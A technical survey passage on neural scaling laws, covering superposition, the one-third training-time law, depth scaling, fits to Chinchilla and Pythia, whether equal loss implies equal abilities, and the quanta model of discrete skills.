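Both values are close to 1, but the wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit measures the combined effect of width and depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats the matching exponent as a reason to test whether interference predicts how loss changes with width or feature statistics. The survey also points out that the toy model only has to preserve features already in its input, whereas a language model has to compute a prediction.

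### A bigram model that depends on word frequencies

In a solvable model of next-word prediction, the exponent does depend on the data. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyze a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. It represents each of d words by a fixed random vector of width m and learns only a linear map from these vectors to predictions, using squared error. They calculated how much worse its predictions are than those of an unrestricted table of word pairs. With plentiful data, this excess loss depends on the exponent a of the word frequencies:

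| Word-frequency exponent | Excess loss as width m grows |
|---|---|
| a above 1 | Falls as m^(−(a−1)) |
| a equal to 1 | Falls as log(d/m)/log d |
| a below 1 | Almost flat until m is comparable to d |

The measured value of a was 0.935 in WikiText-2 and 0.944 in OpenWebText, and models trained on both collections closely matched the predicted curves. At these exponents, widening the model helps far less than it would under a 1/m law. With 50,000 words and a = 1, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduces the excess loss by about 18%, compared with 50% under the 1/m law.

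For a above 1, the exponent matches the one Liu and colleagues found for weak superposition, even though the random vectors here overlap. Overlap alone is therefore not enough to produce the 1/m law. Unlike the model here, the toy model learns its vectors and has a bias and a cutoff at zero that can suppress small interference, which could explain the different result. Language models also learn their vectors and have a nonlinear output, so they are closer to the toy model in these respects.

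### Three terms with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore's 2026 paper on neural scaling universality extends the argument from width to the whole loss curve. Liu and Gore propose that

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where m is width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the floor. The dynamic time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, so it is proportional to the number of steps when the learning rate is constant. Changes in architecture, like changes in data, should mostly affect the coefficients. The width term comes from superposition.

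**Training time.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace the exponent of 1/3 to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible tokens into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model needs widely spread scores. Let β be the typical spread, and suppose that the model already ranks the tokens correctly. It is still unsure when the top two scores are nearly tied, and the share of inputs with such near-ties is proportional to 1/β. The loss therefore falls as 1/β, and its slope falls as 1/β². Since gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to this slope,

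dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Training eight times longer halves this part of the loss. The argument assumes that the target distributions are sharply peaked and that β is large but still far below its final value. When the target distributions were flat, the loss in the toy model fell almost exponentially.

In Pythia models, the spread of the scores at first grew with an exponent close to 1/3, as predicted. It then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The derivation doesn't cover this later stage, but the paper attributes the continued fall in loss to changes in the directions of the weights, which also produced an exponent near 1/3 in simulations. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to every softmax in a transformer, including those that determine which earlier tokens the model attends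 to.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers of a language model do similar work and that their errors partly cancel, as in an ensemble of separate models, so the squared error falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the representations of 99.6% of tokens by small and fairly even amounts. The changes shrank roughly as 1/ℓ in deeper models. Successive changes were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the alternative that the layers move each representation along a smooth path in small steps. In a toy network, that alternative gave an exponent of 3 after full training.

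It remained unclear why the layers are similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) investigates whether the nonlinearity of attention is the cause. It notes that an earlier theory of models with linear attention ties the depth exponent to the spectrum of the data.

### From three terms to model size and compute

The familiar laws for model size and compute follow from this formula. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so the width and depth terms both fall as N^(−1/3). For a fixed N, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ), which makes the width term twice the depth term.

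If the learning rate and batch size stay the same and the model sees each token once, τ is proportional to the amount of data D. Compute is about 6ND. The best way to spend it makes the data term equal to the size term, so N and D both grow as C^(1/2) and

L − L₀ ∝ C^(−1/6)

A tenfold increase in compute leaves 68% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

With the coefficients Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla data, a model 2,048 units wide and 32 layers deep is close to the best shape. It has about 1.6 billion parameters and is best trained on about 59 billion tokens. Limited training then contributes 0.28 nats to its reducible loss, limited width 0.19 and limited depth 0.09.

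### Fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

In their main fits, Liu and Gore fix the exponents at their theoretical values and adjust only the coefficients. Fitting the exponents as well is a stricter test. Pythia has published checkpoints from throughout training, and Farseer is a set of 404 training runs in which width and depth grow in proportion.

| Data | Width | Depth | Model size | Time or data |
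|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, four models | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, about 200 runs | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

All the values are near the predictions, but several differ from them by more than their error ranges. The fourth row, from the paper on depth, uses nearly the same data as the third, yet its data exponent is four standard errors lower, so the choice of runs and fitting method matters more than the stated errors suggest. Liu and Gore also dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss. They expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, but they chose the number of runs to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of the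 fitted coefficients.

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately at each model size. The data exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Separate fits have many more free constants than a joint formula, but they allow the exponent to change with model size.

The evidence for the compute exponent is partly circular. Liu and Gore found the best model size at each level of compute by fitting curves that assumed exponents of 1/3, and the resulting losses followed C^(−1/6) closely in both Chinchilla and Farseer. Barkeshli and colleagues interpolated the Chinchilla losses with a small neural network, without assuming such a formula. They obtained 0.16, close to 1/6, which supports the compute exponent but not the explanation for it.

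The width coefficient is 539 for Pythia and 381 for Chinchilla, and the depth coefficient is 7.3 for Pythia and 3.0 for Chinchilla. The two model families differ in training data, test text and training settings, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in coefficients is due to data.

### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, generated random walks on it, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the curves much better than exponentials.

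This result supports Liu and Gore's claim that power laws can arise without power laws in the data. But it does not support fixed exponents. On a smaller graph, with 1,000 points and 5,000 links, the exponents were 0.67 and 0.68. The group's simplified versions of English also gave different model-size exponents:

| Training text | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
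| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text, standard training setup | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, which used a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. With the other rows' rule, the model-size exponent for natural text was about 0.5. Changing the rule therefore changed the exponent, although under Liu and Gore's hypothesis such details should affect only the coefficients.

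Because these models grew only in width, the prediction of 1/3 arguably does not apply to them, but the 1/m law does. In a two-layer model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most parameters are in the token vectors unless the model is very wide, and the number of parameters in those vectors is proportional to m. The law then predicts a model-size exponent between about 0.7 and 1. The exponent for word pairs is consistent with this, but the exponents for natural text are too low. These models may, however, be too small for Liu and Gore's formula to hold.

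### Early and late training

Cagnetta and colleagues used text statistics to predict data exponents of 0.14 and 0.19, both well below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's output distributions are fairly flat, the softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the distributions become peaked and the exponent rises to 1/3.

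The early part of Pythia's training deviates from the one-third law. But the fits that produced 0.14 and 0.19 omit the loss floor, which could account for some of the gap. This omission could also explain why the measured exponent on TinyStories fell with more data, although the proposal predicts a rise.

Two experiments could help distinguish between the theories. Researchers could train large models to a late stage on texts with different predicted exponents, fit the loss with a floor, and check whether the exponents converge on 1/3. They could also train models on a limited dataset many times over. If sampling noise hides the weaker correlations, as in the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, further passes over the same tokens cannot reveal them. Liu and Gore expect more training steps to keep lowering the loss, even on reused text, if the text is varied enough.

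### Missing features and noisy features

In the weak case, a model with m dimensions represents the m most frequent features and lacks the others. As the width increases, the model gains features in order of frequency, and each appears abruptly when the width reaches its rank. If a tester could match features with abilities, they could use the assumptions that give the power law m^(−(a−1)) to answer all three questions about skills.

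Weak superposition doesn't fit language models, which represent every token. If tokens are the features, a model 1,000 dimensions wide in weak superposition would represent only 1,000 of its 50,000 tokens, and the missing ones would make up about a third of the tokens in ordinary text. Strong superposition fits the losses of language models much better. In this case, models of every width represent all the features, but narrower models represent them with more noise. The noise declines gradually as width increases, so the theory doesn't give a list of what a small model lacks.

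It gives little information about order either. The toy models represent the most frequent m²/2 features more cleanly than the rest, but m²/2 exceeds a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at a width of only about 320 dimensions. Nearly all language models are wider than that, so all the tokens fall on the same side of this boundary. The boundary might separate abstract concepts if there are millions of them, since m²/2 is about 8 million at a width of 4,096.

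Superposition can also stop a network from learning frequent features before rare ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*) trained a small network to reproduce 1,024 features of unequal frequency and importance. Without superposition, it learned frequent features first. After 1,000 units of time, one such network had learned roughly the 400 most frequent features and almost nothing of the others. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as i^(−a) and the weight to be learned for it falls as i^(−b), the loss without superposition falls with time as t^(−(a+2b−1)/a). When they compressed the features through fixed random vectors, the network learned all of them in parallel, and the exponent for time was about 1 whatever the values of a and b.

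They could not explain why the exponent is 1. This exponent differs from the 1/3 in Liu and Gore's formula, perhaps because the network uses squared error and has no softmax. The network's random vectors also mix frequent and rare features more evenly than learned vectors might. Still, the result shows that unequal frequencies do not guarantee that features are learned in a particular order.

The one-third law for training time does not describe individual skills. Its derivation uses only how peaked the target distributions are, so it would be the same for a model learning chemistry or French. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that models with equal loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in abilities such as reasoning.

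### An error for each feature

Researchers could learn more about skills from the strong case if they tracked each feature's error instead of averaging over all features. Suppose interference leaves feature i with an error of k_i/m, where m is the model's width, and a task that depends on the feature works once that error falls to 0.01. A feature with k = 10 becomes usable at a width of 1,000, and one with k = 100 at a width of 10,000. As width grows, the gradual decline in error would then make features usable in order of increasing k.

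Researchers can calculate these errors from the toy model's trained vectors. The errors are unlikely to be equal, since frequent features have longer vectors. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalizes the theory of Liu and colleagues and finds that the representation adapts to unequal frequencies. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) already combines a separate signal-to-interference ratio for each feature with a threshold. Its threshold determines whether researchers can match a neuron between separately trained models, not whether a model can perform a task.

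The threshold for a skill would be a new assumption, and how abruptly the skill appears would depend on it. Researchers would also need to know which features the skill uses. Even then, clean features might not be enough, because a model can represent two numbers accurately and still be unable to add them. Addition requires a computation that the toy model leaves out.

### Coefficients for separate domains

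Liu and Gore's formula includes computation through its depth term. It could be fitted separately to text from different domains, such as code, arithmetic and stories, with the same exponents but different coefficients. Each domain would then have separate coefficients for width and depth, which would give more information than the single coefficient per task in the variance-limited case.

Consider two imaginary domains and two models with the same number of parameters, about 3.2 billion:

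| Domain | Width and depth coefficients | Width 4,096, 16 layers | Width 2,048, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly limited by width | 600 and 2 | 0.27 nats | 0.32 nats |
| Mostly limited by depth | 200 and 12 | 0.80 nats | 0.29 nats |

The entries are the parts of the loss due to width and depth. Making the model narrower and deeper slightly worsens its predictions in one domain and greatly improves them in the other. A developer could not have foreseen this from the shared exponents.

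Existing fits do not show whether real domains differ in this way. When Liu, Liu and Gore fitted the losses of language models on four text collections, they used one coefficient for all four and let only the limiting loss vary. The lines looked parallel, so broad collections of English text may differ little. Narrower domains might differ more, but each would still have only a smoothly declining average loss, with no point at which an ability appears.

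The coefficients would also have to be measured, because no one can yet calculate them from the data. Liu and Gore propose measuring them while making controlled changes to the mixture of training text. If researchers did this for each domain separately and fitted the exponents instead of fixing them, they could also check whether the exponents are the same for code as for stories.

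## Why one exponent fits many different sets of abilities

The theories so far all calculate the loss as an average over very many small errors. Depending on the theory, these errors belong to cells of a manifold, modes of a spectrum, context lengths or features, or they come from random variation between networks. Their average can shrink at the same rate for different reasons, so a measured exponent is not enough to determine which errors remain.

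### Many routes to an exponent of 0.5

Very different assumptions lead to an exponent of 0.5:

| Theory | Assumption that gives 0.5 | How errors disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Intrinsic dimension d = 8 | Gradually, everywhere at once |
| Random features | Variances fall as i^(−1.5) | Gradually, largest variance first |
| Weak superposition | Feature frequencies fall as i^(−1.5) | Suddenly, most frequent feature first |
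| Discrete skills | Skill frequencies fall as i^(−1.5) | Suddenly, most frequent skill first |
| Strong superposition | A deep network grows only in width | Gradually, for all features |
| Text correlations (data exponent) | γ = β | Short contexts first, at an unspecified speed |

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the theory of discrete skills, in which a model either has a skill or lacks it. For weak superposition, the exponent describes scaling with width, but the parameter count of Liu and colleagues' toy model is proportional to its width, so the exponent of 0.5 applies to both width and parameter count.

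The manifold and random-feature assumptions can describe the same data. For example, a typical kernel with four continuous derivatives on an eight-dimensional manifold has modes whose variances fall as i^(−1.5). Discrete skills are a different assumption, but they can produce the same loss curve as random features. If fully learning component i, whether a mode or a skill, reduces the loss by i^(−1.5), the reducible loss is about 2/n^0.5 for a model that has learned n skills and 3.76/N^0.5 for a student with N random features. The two curves match at all but the smallest sizes if one skill takes up as much capacity as 3.5 features.

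The two theories still disagree about any particular component. For the 1,000th, they imply:

| Reducible loss | Share of mode 1,000 learned | Skill 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 5% | Absent |
| 0.064 | 63% | Absent |
| 0.062 | 65% | Present |
| 0.020 | 98% | Present |

Someone who saw only the loss could not tell whether a component was more than half learned or about to appear from nothing.

Other measurements can distinguish some of the theories. When the size exponent is 0.5, the random-features theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5 as well, whereas the discrete-skills theory predicts one third. Results on individual examples provide another test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) notes that the manifold theory predicts steady improvement on every example, but that Kaplun and colleagues (2022) found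 some examples that do not follow this pattern. Such tests can rule out a theory, but they cannot show which abilities correspond to the components of a theory that passes them.

### Swapping the names of two skills

Suppose that text calls on separate skills. Skill k helps with a fraction p_k of all tokens and saves g_k nats on each of them. If u_k(N) is the share of the skill that a model of size N has yet to learn, the loss is

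L(N) = E + p₁g₁u₁(N) + p₂g₂u₂(N) + …

No term in the loss formula identifies a particular skill. Suppose addition is the 100th most common skill in one body of text and conjugating French verbs is the 10,000th, and that the two are equally hard to learn and reduce the loss by the same number of nats per use. In a second body of text, they trade places. A model with room for 1,000 skills learns to add but not conjugate from the first text, and the reverse from the second. The curves relating loss to model size, data and training time are the same for both texts.

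Different sets of skills can produce the same average loss even if the skills are used at different frequencies. A skill that saves 0.1 nats on 1% of tokens and one that saves 1 nat on 0.1% of tokens both lower the average loss by 0.001 nats, so we can't tell from the average loss which one a model has learned.

Real networks show a milder version of this ambiguity even when the data stay the same. In an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, Michaud and colleagues found that the results for model size were noisier than those for data. They suggest that the random initial weights influence which subtasks a network of a given size learns. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chughtai and colleagues in which networks with the same architecture and order of training data learned different representations in different orders.

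### A skill too rare to move the average

If skill frequencies fall as i^(−1.5), the 10,000th skill helps with about 4 tokens in 10 million. Suppose that it saves 5 nats each time. Learning it lowers the average loss by

0.0000004 × 5 = 0.000002 nats

This skill changes the loss by 0.000002 nats. A loss reported to four decimal places cannot show a change smaller than 0.0001 nats, which is 50 times that effect. Random variation between training runs is larger still, as the limiting loss that Kim and colleagues estimated shifted by up to 0.02 nats from one random seed to another, or 10,000 times the effect of this skill.

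A bigger test set does not easily solve the problem. Michaud and colleagues measured losses on about 10 million tokens, of which only about four would use such a skill. If individual token losses have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 10 million tokens has a sampling error of about 0.0006 nats, 300 times the effect. Comparing two models on the same tokens would reduce this error, but a tester who knew which four tokens used the skill would do far better to look at them directly.

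Saving 5 nats on one of those tokens multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 150, for example from 0.6% to 90%. On a test made up of such tokens, a model would therefore go from almost total failure to almost total success. Whole groups of skills can also go unnoticed in the average loss. If each skill saves 5 nats per use, the thousand skills ranked just below the 10,000th together account for only about 0.002 nats of it.

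### Models with equal loss

A model's loss might determine its abilities, even though the scaling exponent does not. Perhaps any two models with a loss of 2.0 nats can do the same things, regardless of their size or how long they trained.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found evidence for this. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested the models on 12 benchmarks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematical word problems. For each benchmark, the scores of all three models lay on the same curve when plotted against the loss. A small model late in training scored like a large model at the same loss much earlier in its training. Another 28 models with up to 6 billion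 parameters, each trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, gave the same result.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to different architectures. It used more than 6,000 saved models and measured the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, rather than the share of questions answered correctly. Transformers and Mamba models trained on the same text followed nearly the same curve from general loss to benchmark loss. Size and optimizer settings made little difference. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly.

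Two papers reach similar conclusions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of expanding a limited training set and finds that all runs fall on one curve, though it averages accuracy over five benchmarks, which could hide differences between the benchmarks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) take the match between loss and ability as a working assumption, then test it on models with 4 to 268 million parameters. The models differed in architecture and training settings but learned from the same educational web text. Models with equal loss had similar accuracy on benchmarks that models this small can partly solve.

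This evidence is strong for common benchmarks, but when all models score at chance on a hard test, their agreement is little evidence that they have the same abilities. None of these studies looked for skills as rare as the one above, and two models could differ in thousands of such skills and still fit the same curve.

### Equal loss with unequal abilities

Some experiments contradict the match between loss and ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text whose entropy they could calculate, until the loss was almost as low as possible. They adapted the models to classification tasks, either by training the whole model further or training only a simple classifier on its internal representations. Larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Continuing pre-training after the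 loss had stopped falling also improved the results.

At the lowest possible loss, all models give the same next-token probabilities on text like the training text, so they must be equal in any skill measured from those probabilities. The models in the experiment differed in how easily they could learn something new, which the loss does not measure. The experiment also depended on simple artificial text, since nobody can train a model to the entropy of natural text.

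Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar effect with natural text. They changed only the weight decay and then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning tasks. These are the losses before fine-tuning for a model with a billion parameters, trained on 140 tokens per parameter:

| Weight decay | Loss before fine-tuning | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
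|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Better |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Better |

The model with the lowest loss was the worst starting point for adaptation, although lower loss tended to go with better results overall. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large models trained for a long time, lower loss may matter more than easier adaptation.

The findings are compatible because both studies tested models after further training, whereas Du and colleagues tested them directly. But developers almost always fine-tune a model before releasing it, so the results after fine-tuning matter more for predicting what a released model can do.

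A more direct exception comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical text. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss. Scores on TriviaQA (factual questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) rose as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) rose at first and then dropped, even though the loss kept falling. Among models with identical loss, those that used more computation per token were better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning and extra computation at test time did not remove this difference.

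Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) obtained a related result in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* by running the same layers several times in a row. Their looped language models had a higher loss than an ordinary 24-layer model trained on the same text, but came close to it on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat it. An experiment with addition suggests why. A single layer applied 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers correctly in 99.6% of cases. With the same number of parameters, a single layer applied once got essentially none right. Addition therefore depended more on the number of successive computation steps than on the number of parameters, whereas recalling facts depends heavily on parameters.

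These results narrow the rule that Mayilvahanan and colleagues proposed. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, looped models or mathematical word problems. They did test HellaSwag, and Nakamura and colleagues also found that scores on it followed the loss. Equal loss on the same text seems to be good evidence of equal knowledge, but weaker evidence of equal reasoning when architectures differ in how much computation they apply to each token.

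### A separate curve for each task

The studies for and against the match are consistent with each other if the training text and the general type of architecture define a curve of abilities, and the loss determines a model's position on it. A better scaling law then lets a developer reach a given point on the curve with less compute, while changing the training text produces a different curve. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a second stage of training, on a different mixture of text, in which lower final training losses went with worse benchmark scores. The report attributes this to a mismatch between the new mixture and the benchmarks.

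Even when the curve is stable, someone has to measure it for each task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the link between general loss and task loss by

L_task − E_task = K (L − E)^κ

and fit K, κ and the two floors to between 200 and 800 saved models for each combination of architecture and training text. If the general loss falls as A/N^α, the task loss falls with exponent ακ. For example, with α = 0.34, a hundredfold larger model has 4.8 times less reducible loss on a task with κ = 1, and 23 times less on a task with κ = 2. A theory of scaling exponents supplies α. None of the theories above supplies κ or K, and without them α says nothing about a particular task.

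For many tasks, accuracy does not follow a simple curve. Lourie and colleagues note that the relationship between loss and ability can be hard to predict and may reverse direction. They cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, performance on four benchmarks stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to improve. Two of the benchmarks were collections of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two were English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. They could find this threshold only by training models that crossed it. The value also depends on their tokenizer and training text, so it does not carry over to other models.

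Part of the difficulty is that averaging the loss discards information. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that openly available models with the same validation loss scored differently across tasks, so it gives more weight to the tokens that call on the abilities a task needs. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier accuracy and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for curves fitted to the average loss, even though the curves were given the exact future loss. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version of the network with no loss information made better forecasts than a version given average probabilities instead of individual ones.

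### How a scoring rule can make progress look sudden

Some sudden jumps in ability come from the way a test is scored. Du and colleagues discuss this explanation, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If an answer has T tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^T. Since the loss per token on the task is ℓ = −ln p, this equals

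e^(−Tℓ)

For a ten-token answer, a rise in p from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the success rate from 35% to 90%. To see how this looks as models grow, suppose that the loss on the task falls with an exponent of 0.5 and has no floor:

| Relative model size | Probability per token | Loss per token | Ten-token answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 43 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% |
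| 4,800 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

Between the two smallest models, the loss per token falls by two thirds, exactly as the power law predicts. The success rate rises a hundredfold from a level that most tests would record as zero, so a tester who looked only at complete answers would report a new ability.

The scoring rule makes the score seem to start rising suddenly, but the rise is still gradual. In this example, raising the score from 10% to 90% requires a model about 480 times larger. This factor is the same for answers of ten tokens and of a hundred, so longer answers delay the rise without shortening it. If real models go from 10% to 90% over a much narrower range of sizes, their loss on that task must be falling more steeply than this power law predicts.

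The calculation needs the loss on the task itself, not the average loss over all text. With an average loss of 2 nats per token, it would predict a correct ten-token answer about twice in a billion attempts, but models with that average loss answer many questions correctly. So even if every sudden jump came from scoring, a forecast of the average loss would not be enough to predict when the jump would happen.

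Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues tested this on the two collections of exam questions, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string of tokens. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice, which can rise smoothly, but it still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a smooth power law in the loss on correct answers even for a benchmark on which the model never beat chance. These findings need not conflict. A model can learn what answers usually look like and raise the probability of all four options equally, which lowers the loss on the correct one without making the model better at choosing it. A forecast of multiple-choice accuracy must therefore include the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

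Anwar and colleagues add that a smooth measure of progress helps forecasters only if they can identify it before the ability appears. They think there isn't enough evidence to show that such a measure exists for every ability that seems to emerge suddenly.

### What a forecast of abilities would need

To extend any of these theories to abilities, researchers would have to add information that the exponent does not contain:

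- **A list of skills.** Researchers would have to draw it up in advance. Anwar and colleagues doubt that an accurate breakdown into skills will be available for many of the abilities that matter.
- **A weight for each skill.** This is the share of tokens on which the skill helps, multiplied by the number of nats it saves. If the list is complete, the weights add up to the reducible loss of a model with none of the skills.
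- **A threshold for each skill.** This is the model size, amount of data or computation at which the skill appears, along with how wide the transition is. The results on looped models suggest that the threshold may also depend on the number of successive computations.
- **Dependencies between skills.** A model that cannot add single digits will not add long numbers, however often long sums occur in its training text. Weights alone would give the wrong order.
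- **A map from skills to test scores.** It has to include the length of the answers, the scoring rule, the options in a multiple-choice question and any fine-tuning before the test.

Researchers can reject a proposed set of abilities if its weights and thresholds together don't reproduce the measured loss curve. This check is weak because swapping the names of two abilities or adding a rare one leaves the curve unchanged.

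These inputs matter most for dangerous abilities. Before training a larger model, a developer may want to know whether it will be able to find and exploit flaws in software, so that safeguards are ready in time. But the relevant text may be so rare that the ability hardly affects the average loss. Every smaller model may also perform at chance, or the ability may become visible only after fine-tuning. Anwar and colleagues see a risk in this combination of predictable overall performance and unpredictable specific abilities, because the predictability encourages developers to keep scaling even though it is hard to anticipate what the next model will be able to do.

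Measured curves from loss to ability cannot show what a model will be able to do at a lower loss than any model trained on the same text has reached. In the setting of Du and colleagues, suppose a developer's best model had a loss of 2.3 nats. Even with a perfect forecast that the next model would reach 2.1, the developer could not have told from the existing benchmark scores that it would start to solve mathematical word problems.

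## The quanta model: loss as a sum of learned skills

Michaud and colleagues start from skills and derive the loss curve from them, whereas most of the theories above work in the opposite direction. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces called quanta, named after Max Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or any other basic skill that helps to predict some tokens. For example, continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires arithmetic, because memorizing every sum of that length would be very inefficient.

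### Three hypotheses

The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Prediction breaks down into quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which text calls on the quanta follow a power law.

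Under the third hypothesis, the share of tokens on which the k-th quantum helps is

p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. With α = 0.4, the first quantum helps with 32% of tokens, the tenth with 1.3% and the hundredth with 0.05%.

### From frequencies to exponents

Suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on all the tokens that need later ones, so its average loss is

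L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α)/(α ζ(α+1))

The reducible loss therefore falls as n^(−α). With α = 0.4, about 13% of it remains after a model learns the first 100 quanta, and about 2% after the first 10,000.

Some quanta may reduce the loss more than others. Suppose a model without the right quantum can only guess a token from its overall frequency, while a model with it predicts the token perfectly. Rare quanta then reduce the loss more per use, and the loss contains an extra term proportional to n^(−α) log n, which makes it deviate slightly from a power law. If each quantum instead multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor, all quanta reduce the loss equally per use, and the loss follows a power law again.

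The exponents for model size and data depend on how many quanta each resource allows. For model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number learned is then proportional to N, which gives

α_N = α

For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains a threshold number of examples, τ. A set of D tokens contains about D p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls with exponent

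α_D = α/(α+1)

The data exponent is smaller than the size exponent because each successive quantum is rarer, so it takes more data to learn but no more parameters. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times as many parameters but 25 times as much data, which gives exponents of 0.4 for size and 0.29 for data. The number of training steps has the same exponent as data if the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

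Marcus Hutter had derived the same data exponent in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), which Michaud and colleagues consider arguably the closest earlier work. In Hutter's model, a network learns a feature after seeing it once, which corresponds to τ = 1. The loss then follows a power law on average but varies a lot between training sets, because a rare feature may appear in one set and not in another. A higher threshold reduces this variation. If a training set is expected to contain 1,000 examples of a quantum, the actual number typically differs by only about 3%.

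### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data made to fit it. In each subtask, the network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. The positions differ between subtasks, and 500 additional bits identify the subtask. Knowing only two of the three relevant bits does not help the network predict the answer. The subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

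"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes experiments on networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units and training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for the more common subtasks.

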